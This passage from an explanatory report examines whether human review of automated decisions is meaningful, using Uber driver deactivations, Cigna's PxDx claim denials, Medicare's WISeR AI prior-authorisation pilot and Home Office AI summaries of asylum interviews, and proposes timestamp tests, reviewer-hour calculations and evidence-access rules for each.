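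Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that European guidelines require the person who intervenes to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Membership of a risk team proves neither. A company could show competence with each reviewer's training record and results from a test on sample fraud cases. Authority is easiest to show with past cases in which a reviewer cleared a driver whom the software had flagged, and the driver kept the account. The file for each decision should contain the evidence the reviewer consulted, such as the route, the traffic at the time and the driver's reply, and a reason that refers to that evidence.

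An interview is useful evidence, but a company could turn it into another formality by having staff read a script and confirm the block whatever the driver says. A reviewer could also properly clear or confirm a suspected detour from the route data alone. The driver's account matters most when the data cannot explain the behaviour, for instance if a passenger asked for the detour.

The finding mattered because the court held that drivers have a right to an explanation only of solely automated decisions. Uber had to explain its decisions to the three drivers but not to the one it had interviewed. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. Under this reading, a company also benefits from claiming human involvement. Six months later, a court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the deactivation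 of two drivers. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a further €4,000 accrued for each additional day.

### When a temporary block is the decision

Uber said it reviewed fraud cases before any permanent deactivation. Even if true, this does not address the finding on temporary blocks. The CNIL explains that these count as decisions with a significant effect because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money. A hypothetical driver who earns €150 a day loses €600 in a four-day block and may still owe rent on the car. The driver does not get that money back when the account reopens.

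Uber's better argument is that the blocks were brief. A ten-minute block between two trips may not affect a driver significantly, but one that lasts a weekend probably does, and blocks that are "usually brief" could include some that long. Uber would need to show the distribution of block lengths, including the longest.

A human-review control for driver deactivations should apply to any restriction that stops a driver from receiving trips, whatever its name or expected length. The restriction may start only after a reviewer has examined it and recorded a decision to impose it. A permanent removal needs its own review, even if a temporary block on the same driver was reviewed a month earlier.

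### The two-timestamp test

To check the rule, a tester needs two times for each case:

- R, when the reviewer recorded the decision
- E, when the effect began.

The case passes if R exists and is earlier than E. If R is later or missing, the case fails.

For Uber's drivers, E is the moment the app stopped offering trips, which the tester should take from the system that assigns trips. The time of the notification is unsuitable because a company could block an account on Monday, review the case on Tuesday and send the notification on Wednesday, making it look as if the review came before the block. R is the moment the reviewer submitted a decision, not when they opened the file, and staff should not be able to edit that time afterwards.

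The tester should start from a complete list of blocks and look for the review of each one, because a list of reviews would leave out the blocks that nobody reviewed, which are the worst failures. A computer can compare the time of every block with the time of its review, so the tester doesn't need to rely on a sample.

This invented log shows three cases from one week:

| Driver | Reason for the flag | Review opened | Review completed (R) | Trips stopped (E) | Result |
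|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suspected detours | Monday 15:05 | Monday 15:40 | Monday 15:41 | Pass |
| B | Trips accepted but not completed | Wednesday 10:10 | Wednesday 10:30 | Monday 11:02 | Fail |
| C | Low ratings | Tuesday 13:50 | Tuesday 14:20 | Tuesday 14:00 | Fail |

Driver A kept working until the reviewer had decided, and the block followed a minute later. Driver B lost trips for 47 hours and 28 minutes before the review ended. This case fails even if the reviewer then cleared B and reopened the account at once, because B had already lost two days' work. Driver C was blocked while a reviewer was still reading the file. A tester who used the time the reviewer opened the file would pass this case, although the reviewer had not yet decided and could no longer prevent the harm.

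The test shows only the order of events. Driver A's reviewer might have spent the 35 minutes comparing routes or in an unrelated meeting, so the record of a pass must include the reviewer's notes and sources.

### A lock on the account system

The timestamp test finds violations after a driver has lost income. To prevent them, the company can build the rule into the system that changes an account's status. That system would block a driver only if the request included the reference number of a completed review. It would also check that the review concerned the same driver and restriction, and that the reviewer had decided to impose it.

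Before launch, a tester can try to defeat this lock on a copy of the system by sending deactivation requests with no review, an unfinished review, another driver's review or a review that cleared the driver. The lock should reject all of them. The tester should repeat these attempts through every route that can change an account, including the fraud software, the screens that support staff use and any bulk-update tool, because a single unprotected route is enough to allow automatic deactivation again. Once the lock is in use, the timestamp test should find no failures, and any failure means that someone or something has bypassed the lock.

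The lock also changes who pays for a slow review. If software blocks the driver first, each hour in the queue costs the driver money and costs the company little, so the company has only a weak reason to hire more reviewers. If the review has to come first, a driver suspected of fraud keeps driving while the case waits. This is tolerable for inflated fares, because the company can refund the passenger and seek the money from the driver if the reviewer confirms the fraud. With the lock, the company would bear the cost of its own backlog, which it can shorten by hiring more reviewers.

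### Urgent suspensions for safety

If a passenger reports that a driver has just assaulted them or seems drunk, the company cannot responsibly send that driver another passenger while an investigator gathers evidence. The rule needs an exception for such reports, but a loosely worded exception for "safety" could gradually come to include most of the cases the rule is meant to cover.

Neither of the grounds in the Dutch decision would justify deactivating a driver before review. A persistently low rating builds up over many trips, which leaves enough time to review the driver before acting. Suspected fare fraud usually costs money that the company can pay back.

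Even a report of assault does not always require software to act alone. An on-call employee could read it within minutes and decide whether to suspend the driver until a fuller review. That first look would be quick and based on incomplete evidence, but a person would make it before the suspension began. An automatic hold is then needed only for the minutes before that person responds. A workable exception could specify the following, with invented time limits:

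- **Triggers:** a closed list, such as a reported assault, suspected intoxication or a serious crash. Fraud and ratings are not on it.
- **Hold:** the software may stop new trips for at most 15 minutes while the on-call employee reads the report.
- **Suspension:** only that employee may extend the hold, for at most 24 hours, and must record why waiting would endanger someone.
- **Full review:** a different reviewer decides within those 24 hours, after inviting the driver to respond.
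- **Notice:** the driver learns at once what the allegation is, when the suspension will end and how to reply, unless a detail would expose the person who reported it.
- **Pay:** a driver whom the reviewer clears receives their average earnings for the lost time.

The hardest term to settle is what happens to a suspension when the deadline passes without a decision. The deadline has no effect if the suspension continues, but ending it automatically may return a dangerous driver to the road because a reviewer was ill. One answer is to end the suspension unless a named senior manager reads the file and extends it once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. A company that finds automatic reinstatement too dangerous can avoid it by keeping enough reviewers on duty to meet the deadline.

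Innocent drivers can lose substantial income even when everyone meets the deadlines. Suppose a company suspends 100 drivers a month under the exception, each for a full day worth €150, and the full review clears 60 of them. Without compensation, those 60 drivers together lose €9,000 a month. The suspensions protect passengers and benefit the company, so it is fairer for the company to cover that loss. Compensation would not repair all the harm, since a driver may also miss a rent payment or learn of an assault allegation by phone.

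An exception is not lawful just because the control allows it. A hold that software imposes alone is still an automated decision. If it significantly affects the driver, the company needs one of the exemptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and must provide the safeguards that come with it. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points to further limits on automated deactivation in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states are still writing into national law.

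For urgent cases, the tester compares more timestamps: when the hold began, when the on-call employee decided, when the full review ended and when trips resumed. The tester should also track the share of suspensions that used the urgent exception. If that share rises from 5 per cent in the first month to 40 per cent in the sixth, with no matching rise in serious reports, staff are probably using the exception to avoid reviewing cases first.

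## Health-insurance denials: how much time a reviewer has

The American health insurer Cigna would probably have passed the two-timestamp test. A doctor signed off on every denial from its PxDx system, so a tester would have found a completed review on file for each one. But in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. A control therefore has to specify how long a reviewer gets as well as when the review happens.

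### How PxDx turned down a claim

PxDx is short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses that justified each one. The software compares the diagnosis on each claim with that list and, according to Cigna, automatically approves claims that carry the correct diagnosis codes. If the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary. The denial then goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

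PxDx is far simpler than most AI systems. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The label matters little here, because a computer still proposes an adverse decision that a human is meant to make.

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use professional expertise. Former employees said that medical directors using Cigna's PxDx system saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

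One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. More time would not have helped the doctor who handled the first appeal much, because that doctor did refer to the records but wrongly required an earlier deficiency.

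### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, according to the company documents that ProPublica saw. At the reported average, the total review time was:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

One full-time doctor could work those hours in two and a half weeks. At five minutes per claim, a modest figure assumed for illustration, the doctors would have needed 25,000 hours.

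Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but a rough upper limit follows from the number of denials alone. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, which makes some 3,000 denials a day. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every day, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. An inspector could do this calculation at any insurer with only a count of denials per doctor and a calendar. (The count comes from an internal spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors said that its figures were denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.)

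Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. Under the usual procedure, a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per denial, so an individual review at the usual cost would have cost more than the denial saved.

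Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the list was meant to stop unneeded or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health costs fall. Reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. These are fair reasons to control spending on the nerve test, but they don't justify recording a medical review that the company could not afford to carry out. An insurer in this position can keep paying the small claims, as Cigna had been doing, and reserve its doctors for denials that are worth a proper review.

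### Cigna's defence and the lawsuit

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and, since the patient has already had the treatment, never denies care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They said the directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already took account of the medical literature. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

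The defence is plausible for denials that depend only on the codes. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can confirm the mismatch in seconds, though a clerk could do the same. The defence fails when the decision depends on information missing from the codes, such as a symptom the patient's own doctor recorded in the notes. Cigna admits it has used PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, and van Terheyden's test shows how medical necessity can depend on the individual patient.

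Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They argued that their health plans had promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, since they approved or rejected what PxDx proposed. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans in March 2025. He wrote in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not reasonably treat the promise as kept "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

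For this ruling, the judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true. A judge does not decide the merits at this stage, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Kisting-Leung herself could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Cigna gave evidence that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letter existed for her. If every denial does generate a letter, a tester could start with the letters as a complete list of the system's denials.

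By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. This is almost certainly the same case, since the two sides had proposed 29 October as the deadline for that request. They also proposed that Cigna respond by January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027, and until then the time Cigna's doctors spent on each claim remains in dispute.

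### What lawmakers ask of the reviewer

The patients also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Since ProPublica's report, California's SB 1120 and Arizona's HB 2175 have added similar rules. Between them, they require a qualified human to make the decision, consider the individual patient's clinical information, and exercise independent judgement. Some of these requirements would be much easier for an inspector to test than others.

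An inspector can easily check a doctor's licence against a register. Checking competence in "the specific clinical issues" takes more work, but the inspector can compare each doctor's specialty with the treatments that doctor refused and ask, for example, why a dermatologist refused spinal injections.

An inspector can find some evidence of whether a doctor considered the individual patient. The insurer's system can log which documents the doctor opened before denying a claim, and the inspector can require the denial to cite a fact from them. If the former employees described PxDx correctly, it would fail this test because the medical directors had no patient records in front of them.

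Independent judgement is much harder to observe, because a click does not show whether the doctor exercised any. An inspector would have to test for it indirectly, for instance by giving a second doctor the same files without the software's recommendation and comparing the answers. Maryland requires company doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case, which is also hard to check. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" would find it difficult to comply, but did not say how it would identify them.

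Lawmakers could make such rules easier to enforce by banning the practices that undermine reviewers' independence. An inspector can check whether an insurer's software lets a doctor sign 50 denials with one click, whether doctors receive scorecards on their speed, and whether anyone's pay rises with the number of denials.

### Medicare pays its reviewers' employers out of the savings

The last of these practices is now part of a federal programme. Medicare is the government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional version rarely used prior authorisation, in which a doctor must obtain the insurer's approval before treating the patient. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio,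 Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies use AI to check requests for these services against Medicare's rules. A wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment, rather than with a bill as wrong PxDx denials did.

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that a licensed clinician must make the final determination, but Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes the clinician as validating what the technology has determined. A clinician who validates starts from the machine's answer, and so is more exposed to automation bias than one who has to decide and can start from the patient's records. Critics of the pilot argue that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI.

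HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, the company that reviews requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. This sensible design sends every possible denial to a human. But the clinicians presumably know that the software did not approve any of the cases in their queue, and they could easily take that as a recommendation to refuse.

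CMS pays the companies a percentage of the money saved when their reviews prevent wasteful or inappropriate care. If a company received a hypothetical 10 per cent, denying a $1,000 injection would earn it $100 and approving the injection would earn it nothing, although either decision takes a clinician's time. The company decides how many clinicians to hire, which of them to keep and how long they may spend on a file, knowing that denials bring in the money. Denials can therefore rise without anyone telling clinicians to refuse more.

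CMS has said that it will penalise companies for inappropriate determinations or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). But appeals are a weak signal of wrong denials because most people never appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, only about 12 per cent of denials were appealed in 2023, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Cigna had expected people to appeal about 5 per cent of PxDx denials. The denials that patients contest are probably worse than average, so the reversal rate doesn't give the error rate for all denials, but it is high enough to justify checking the denials that nobody appealed.

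The penalty for inappropriate determinations could work better if CMS looked for them itself. It could have clinicians with no stake in the savings review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, and make their own decisions without seeing the company's. Changing the basis of payment would also help. A fixed fee per review removes the incentive to deny but rewards haste. Hourly payment removes both incentives but costs more if reviewers work slowly, which seems less harmful to patients than an incentive to deny or rush.

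Employers can also pressure reviewers without linking pay to denials. The same newsletter, which campaigns against such practices, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. In 2023 the company set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Employees under that target have little room to disagree with the algorithm, even if written rules give them the authority to do so. An inspector should therefore ask for reviewers' performance targets as well as the company's contract.

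### Fewer procedures, and complaints about delay

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, encounters for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and those for the other covered services fell by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget reports that services outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the drop. But Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may also come from doctors who never requested approval because of the paperwork, and a review of denied requests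 would not find their patients.

Individual complaints are mostly about delay. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for back injections. He had to make the trip twice for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* reports that in Seattle, 83-year-old Keith Magnuson could not have a procedure for his back pain because the programme refused one component of it. An executive of an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks, although the planned limit was 72 hours.

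CMS has acted on some of these delays by ordering Virtix Health, the company responsible for Washington, to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. More than 60 members of Congress want the pilot to end by 31 December 2026, and others have introduced resolutions to repeal it. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the head of the CMS centre in charge of the pilot said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

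Enforcing a deadline risks rushed reviews, because a company that is falling behind can catch up by giving each request less time instead of hiring more clinicians. Turnaround improves either way, so a regulator also needs to know how many reviewer hours the work requires.

### Calculating the reviewer hours

The calculation needs only the number of cases and the time that a careful review takes:

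reviewer hours = cases × minutes per case ÷ 60

An inspector can turn it around to find out how long reviewers could have spent:

minutes per case = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ cases

For PxDx, 100 hours and 300,000 cases give 0.02 minutes, which is the 1.2 seconds again.

An organisation should set the minutes per case by timing careful reviews, because dividing its existing staff's hours by the caseload will always suggest that it has enough people. It can give a random selection of finished files to qualified reviewers who have no quota. They open the patient's records, compare them with the coverage policy and write down a reason for the decision. A second reviewer decides the same files separately. Someone investigates any disagreement between the two, and the organisation excludes quick reviews that missed a relevant fact when it sets the standard.

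Suppose a trial of 20 requests for treatment produces these invented results:

| Type of request | Files | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records plainly meet or fail the policy | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Reviewer must compare several notes and scans | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Reviewer must also telephone the patient's doctor | 2 | 31 | 62 |
| All requests | 20 | 8.5 on average | 170 |

If the insurer receives 1,200 requests a week with the same mix, at a mean of 8.5 minutes each, it needs 1,200 × 8.5 ÷ 60, or 170 reviewer hours. Using the 4-minute median would underestimate this at 80 hours and leave no extra time for the difficult requests, where a reviewer is most likely to change the outcome.

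Reviewers also attend training, answer messages and take breaks. If a full-time reviewer has 28 hours a week for files, six reviewers provide 168 hours, two fewer than the insurer needs. That shortfall would leave about 14 requests undecided each week, and more than 700 would be waiting after a year. Seven reviewers would provide 196 hours, with some slack for illness and busy weeks.

The insurer needs to repeat the trial when the mix of requests changes. If it lets software approve the simplest requests, and these are the 12 in every 20 that take four minutes, reviewers receive 480 requests a week instead of 1,200. The remaining requests take an average of 15.25 minutes, so the weekly work falls only from 170 hours to 122. A manager who kept using the old average of 8.5 minutes would plan for 68 hours, little more than half of what the reviewers need. The same could happen at any company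 that uses AI to automate approvals and leaves the remaining requests to clinicians.

### Why a minimum viewing time is easy to game

Enforcing a minimum review time does not ensure careful review. Suppose an insurer measures how long a careful review takes and then disables the "confirm denial" button until a file has been open for four minutes. A reviewer can open five files in separate windows, answer email for four minutes and then confirm all five denials, and the log will show 20 minutes of review. The rule also holds reviewers up on files that need only 30 seconds, such as duplicate requests, which leaves less time for harder ones.

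Viewing time is still useful as evidence, mainly when it is too short for anyone to have read the necessary documents, which proves that the review did not happen. A long viewing time proves only that the file was open. To find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, the insurer needs to deliberately plant some.

Between such tests, a tester can look for patterns that are harder to dismiss than a single short review. Each pattern can have an innocent cause, so someone should check it before counting it as a breach.

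| Pattern in the log | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many denials confirmed within the same minute | The reviewer finished them earlier and submitted them together | Whether each file has its own notes, with earlier times |
| Viewing times that add up to more than the shift | The reviewer left files open while waiting for documents | Whether the files were open at the same time |
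| Most reviews ending just after the minimum | The files are very similar | Whether reviews of difficult files take longer |
| The oldest case getting older, then a backlog that vanishes in a day | Extra reviewers came in | Staff rotas and minutes per case on that day |
| Reviewers accepting more recommended denials late in a shift | The late files are different | Acceptance rates for files assigned at random |

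Batch denials are the easiest pattern to eliminate, because the insurer can remove the option to confirm several at once. The tester should track both the average age of requests in the queue and the age of the oldest one, even when every review still looks normal, because rising ages show pressure building before reviewers start to hurry. The average alone can hide a difficult request that has waited three weeks if a few hundred simple ones were decided the day they arrived.

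To compare early and late shifts, the insurer should measure the share of the software's recommended denials that reviewers accept. "Approval rate" is ambiguous because it can mean approving the treatment or approving the recommendation to refuse it. Suppose reviewers accept 164 of 200 recommended denials (82 per cent) before three o'clock and 192 of 200 (96 per cent) afterwards. If the insurer assigned the files at random, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Patients in the late group may have lost treatment because a reviewer was tired or had a quota to meet. The insurer should have a different reviewer recheck those 192 denials, and then shorten the shifts or reduce the daily caseload.

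## AI summaries of asylum interviews: what the reviewer must be able to see

Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials without seeing any patient records. Asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have the full record of each claimant's interview, but since April 2026 they have also had an AI summary that takes far less time to read. Even a caseworker with enough time and full authority can refuse a genuine refugee by relying on a summary that omits a decisive fact.

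### The Home Office trials

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises it using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising Home Office notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024.

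| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged | 334 with, 95 without | 270 with, 214 without |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32 per cent) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

The 32 per cent saving implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. They logged the cases themselves, so the figures are approximate.

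Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and withdrew 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or missing information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

In the survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23 per cent were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people if the figure comes from the same survey. According to the news outlet Context, as cited by the campaign group Foxglove, half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The evaluation does not mention this more worrying result.

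The department found no sign that the summaries had made decisions better or worse. This is weak evidence about the tool in ordinary use, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who didn't know that a summary had left out a fact could not report how the omission affected the decision.

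### From the pilot to every caseworker

All asylum caseworkers had the policy search tool by July 2025, and the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Shortly before that date, an MP asked for the tools' error rates. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) gave only the pilot's figures.

Specialists now check a sample of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. It gives no result for the other 19. Specialists reviewed 56 failed or flagged summaries a second time, and 30 failed again.

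*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group, presents this as a higher error rate than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The pilot removed summaries for inaccurate or missing information. According to a Home Office freedom-of-information reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary now fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a summary does not fail for low relevance alone.

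The campaigners estimate that the 203 checks covered 0.3 per cent of about 70,000 cases processed between April and July. Their total looks high, since Tuckett's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) reports that cases awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 2 per cent of them. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a minister confirmed in August that testing of policy search had stopped.

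Outsiders have had difficulty learning more. In June, the ICO (2026) decided that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, completed his inspection before the summary tool went live. His office is considering whether to inspect the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that it regularly monitors the tools and that it will publish updated evaluations.

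The legal position is also unsettled. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, concluded that the department was probably acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's AI Playbook and to meet its domestic and international obligations. It added that the department may breach the UK GDPR if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that claimants could use the opinion to challenge refusals, but the opinion does not bind courts.

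### Why a missing fact is harder to find than a false one

The following invented example shows five passages from a claimant's interview and the AI summary of them. A real interview would be far longer.

| Passage | What the claimant said | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He joined an opposition party in 2019. | He joined an opposition party in 2019. |
| 2 | In March 2022, police in his home town held him for three days and beat him. | Police in his home town detained and beat him in March 2022. |
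| 3 | After his release, he moved to his sister's flat in the capital. | He then moved to the capital to live with his sister. |
| 4 | In June, two police officers came to the flat and asked for him by name. | Nothing |
| None | Nothing | In July, he returned to his home town for a wedding. |
| 5 | He left the country in August. | He left the country in August 2022. |

Both mistakes hurt the claimant's case. The wedding makes him seem unafraid of the police in his home town. The missing visit matters because the Home Office can refuse a claim if the person could reasonably live in safety elsewhere in their own country, and without passage 4 the capital looks safe.

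A caseworker who checks each sentence of the summary against the transcript will find that nobody mentioned a wedding. This check cannot reveal the police visit, because the summary omits it. Once the caseworker deletes the wedding, every remaining sentence is true, but the summary still suggests that the claimant could have stayed in the capital.

| Check | Finds the invented wedding? | Finds the omitted police visit? |
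|---|---|---|
| Read the summary for contradictions | No, it fits the story | No |
| Follow a link from each sentence to its passage | Yes, no passage supports it | Only by chance, if the caseworker reads beyond the linked passage |
| Search the transcript for words in the summary | Yes, "wedding" does not appear | No, the caseworker does not know what to search for |
| Highlight passages that no sentence links to | No | Yes, if the caseworker reads them |
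| Read the whole transcript and compare | Yes | Yes |
| Show the summary to the claimant | Probably | Probably |

Highlighting the unused passages works well here because there is only one, but a summary of a 50-page interview leaves most of the text unused. Checking the highlighted passages would then take almost as long as reading the whole interview. A second AI system could list omissions to help a caseworker decide where to look first, but it may overlook the same fact as the first system.

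Anyone evaluating such a tool therefore needs two measures:

support = statements the transcript confirms ÷ statements in the summary

coverage = important facts in the summary ÷ important facts in the transcript

The invented example summary scores four out of five on both support and coverage. Deleting the wedding raises its support to four out of four, but its coverage stays at four out of five. To measure coverage, someone has to list the important facts from the transcript, preferably before seeing the summary. The Home Office's marking form includes both kinds of error, but a summary does not fail for low relevance alone. This one could therefore pass after the correction even though the police visit is still missing.

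Policy search can also leave out relevant information. An answer can quote a country note correctly but omit the next paragraph, about the police treating members of one party differently. In the pilot, users reported that 82 per cent of their queries produced sufficient information and references, but they could not tell from the answer alone what was missing. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note, which is the right rule if someone checks that they do.

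A reviewer who reads the full transcript still cannot recover what was not recorded in the interview. Tuckett's inspectors found cases in which caseworkers had asked claimants to limit their answers or had not properly explored important facts. The claimant may be the only person who can notice these gaps. Claimants can correct the interview record, according to Illingworth, but they do not see the summary, and the department does not specifically tell them that it used AI.

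### Whether source links help people find errors

A link from a statement to its source is useful only if the caseworker opens it. *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 paper on chatbots, cites earlier research in which people often did not check sources behind clickable links. It cites another study in which sources made people more confident in an AI system's answers. The paper also cites evidence that people engage more with a source when the relevant text appears within the page, for instance under a dropdown button.

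A link can even make a statement seem more credible to a reader who has not checked it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers planted errors in four chatbot statements about a dataset. Some misstated a correct result, and others rested on a calculation with a missing step, such as one that counted people of all ages when the question concerned those aged 45 to 70. Participants tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations, although the researchers had expected citations that highlighted inconsistencies to make wrong statements look less accurate. This added trust is useful when a statement is correct, but it could lead a reviewer to accept the invented wedding.

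*Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports more encouraging results for an interface that lets readers expand a citation to see the supporting excerpt, and then expand that excerpt's own citations, without leaving the page. In a laboratory study, participants used these features and wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as using a chatbot that answers questions about papers. The result supports putting the evidence beside the claim, although revising a claim is a different task from finding a planted error.

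These experiments concern chatbot answers and data, so the Home Office cannot use them to estimate how many errors its caseworkers would find in an interview summary. It could run its own trial with finished cases, planting one false statement and one omission in each summary. Some caseworkers would get no links, some would get clickable links, and others would see the relevant passage beside each statement. With about 100 reviews for each design, the trial would probably detect an increase from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of planted errors that caseworkers find. The department should report the results for omissions separately, because better links may not help caseworkers find them.

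### A rule for access to the evidence

A control for AI summaries of interviews could require the following:

1. The transcript opens beside the summary, in the exact version that the AI system used.
2. Each material statement in the summary links to its passage, which appears next to it. A statement is material if it could change the decision or a reason for it.
3. The caseworker follows every one of these links before deciding, and reads the whole transcript before refusing a claim.
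4. The system records which version, pages and linked passages the caseworker opened, and when.

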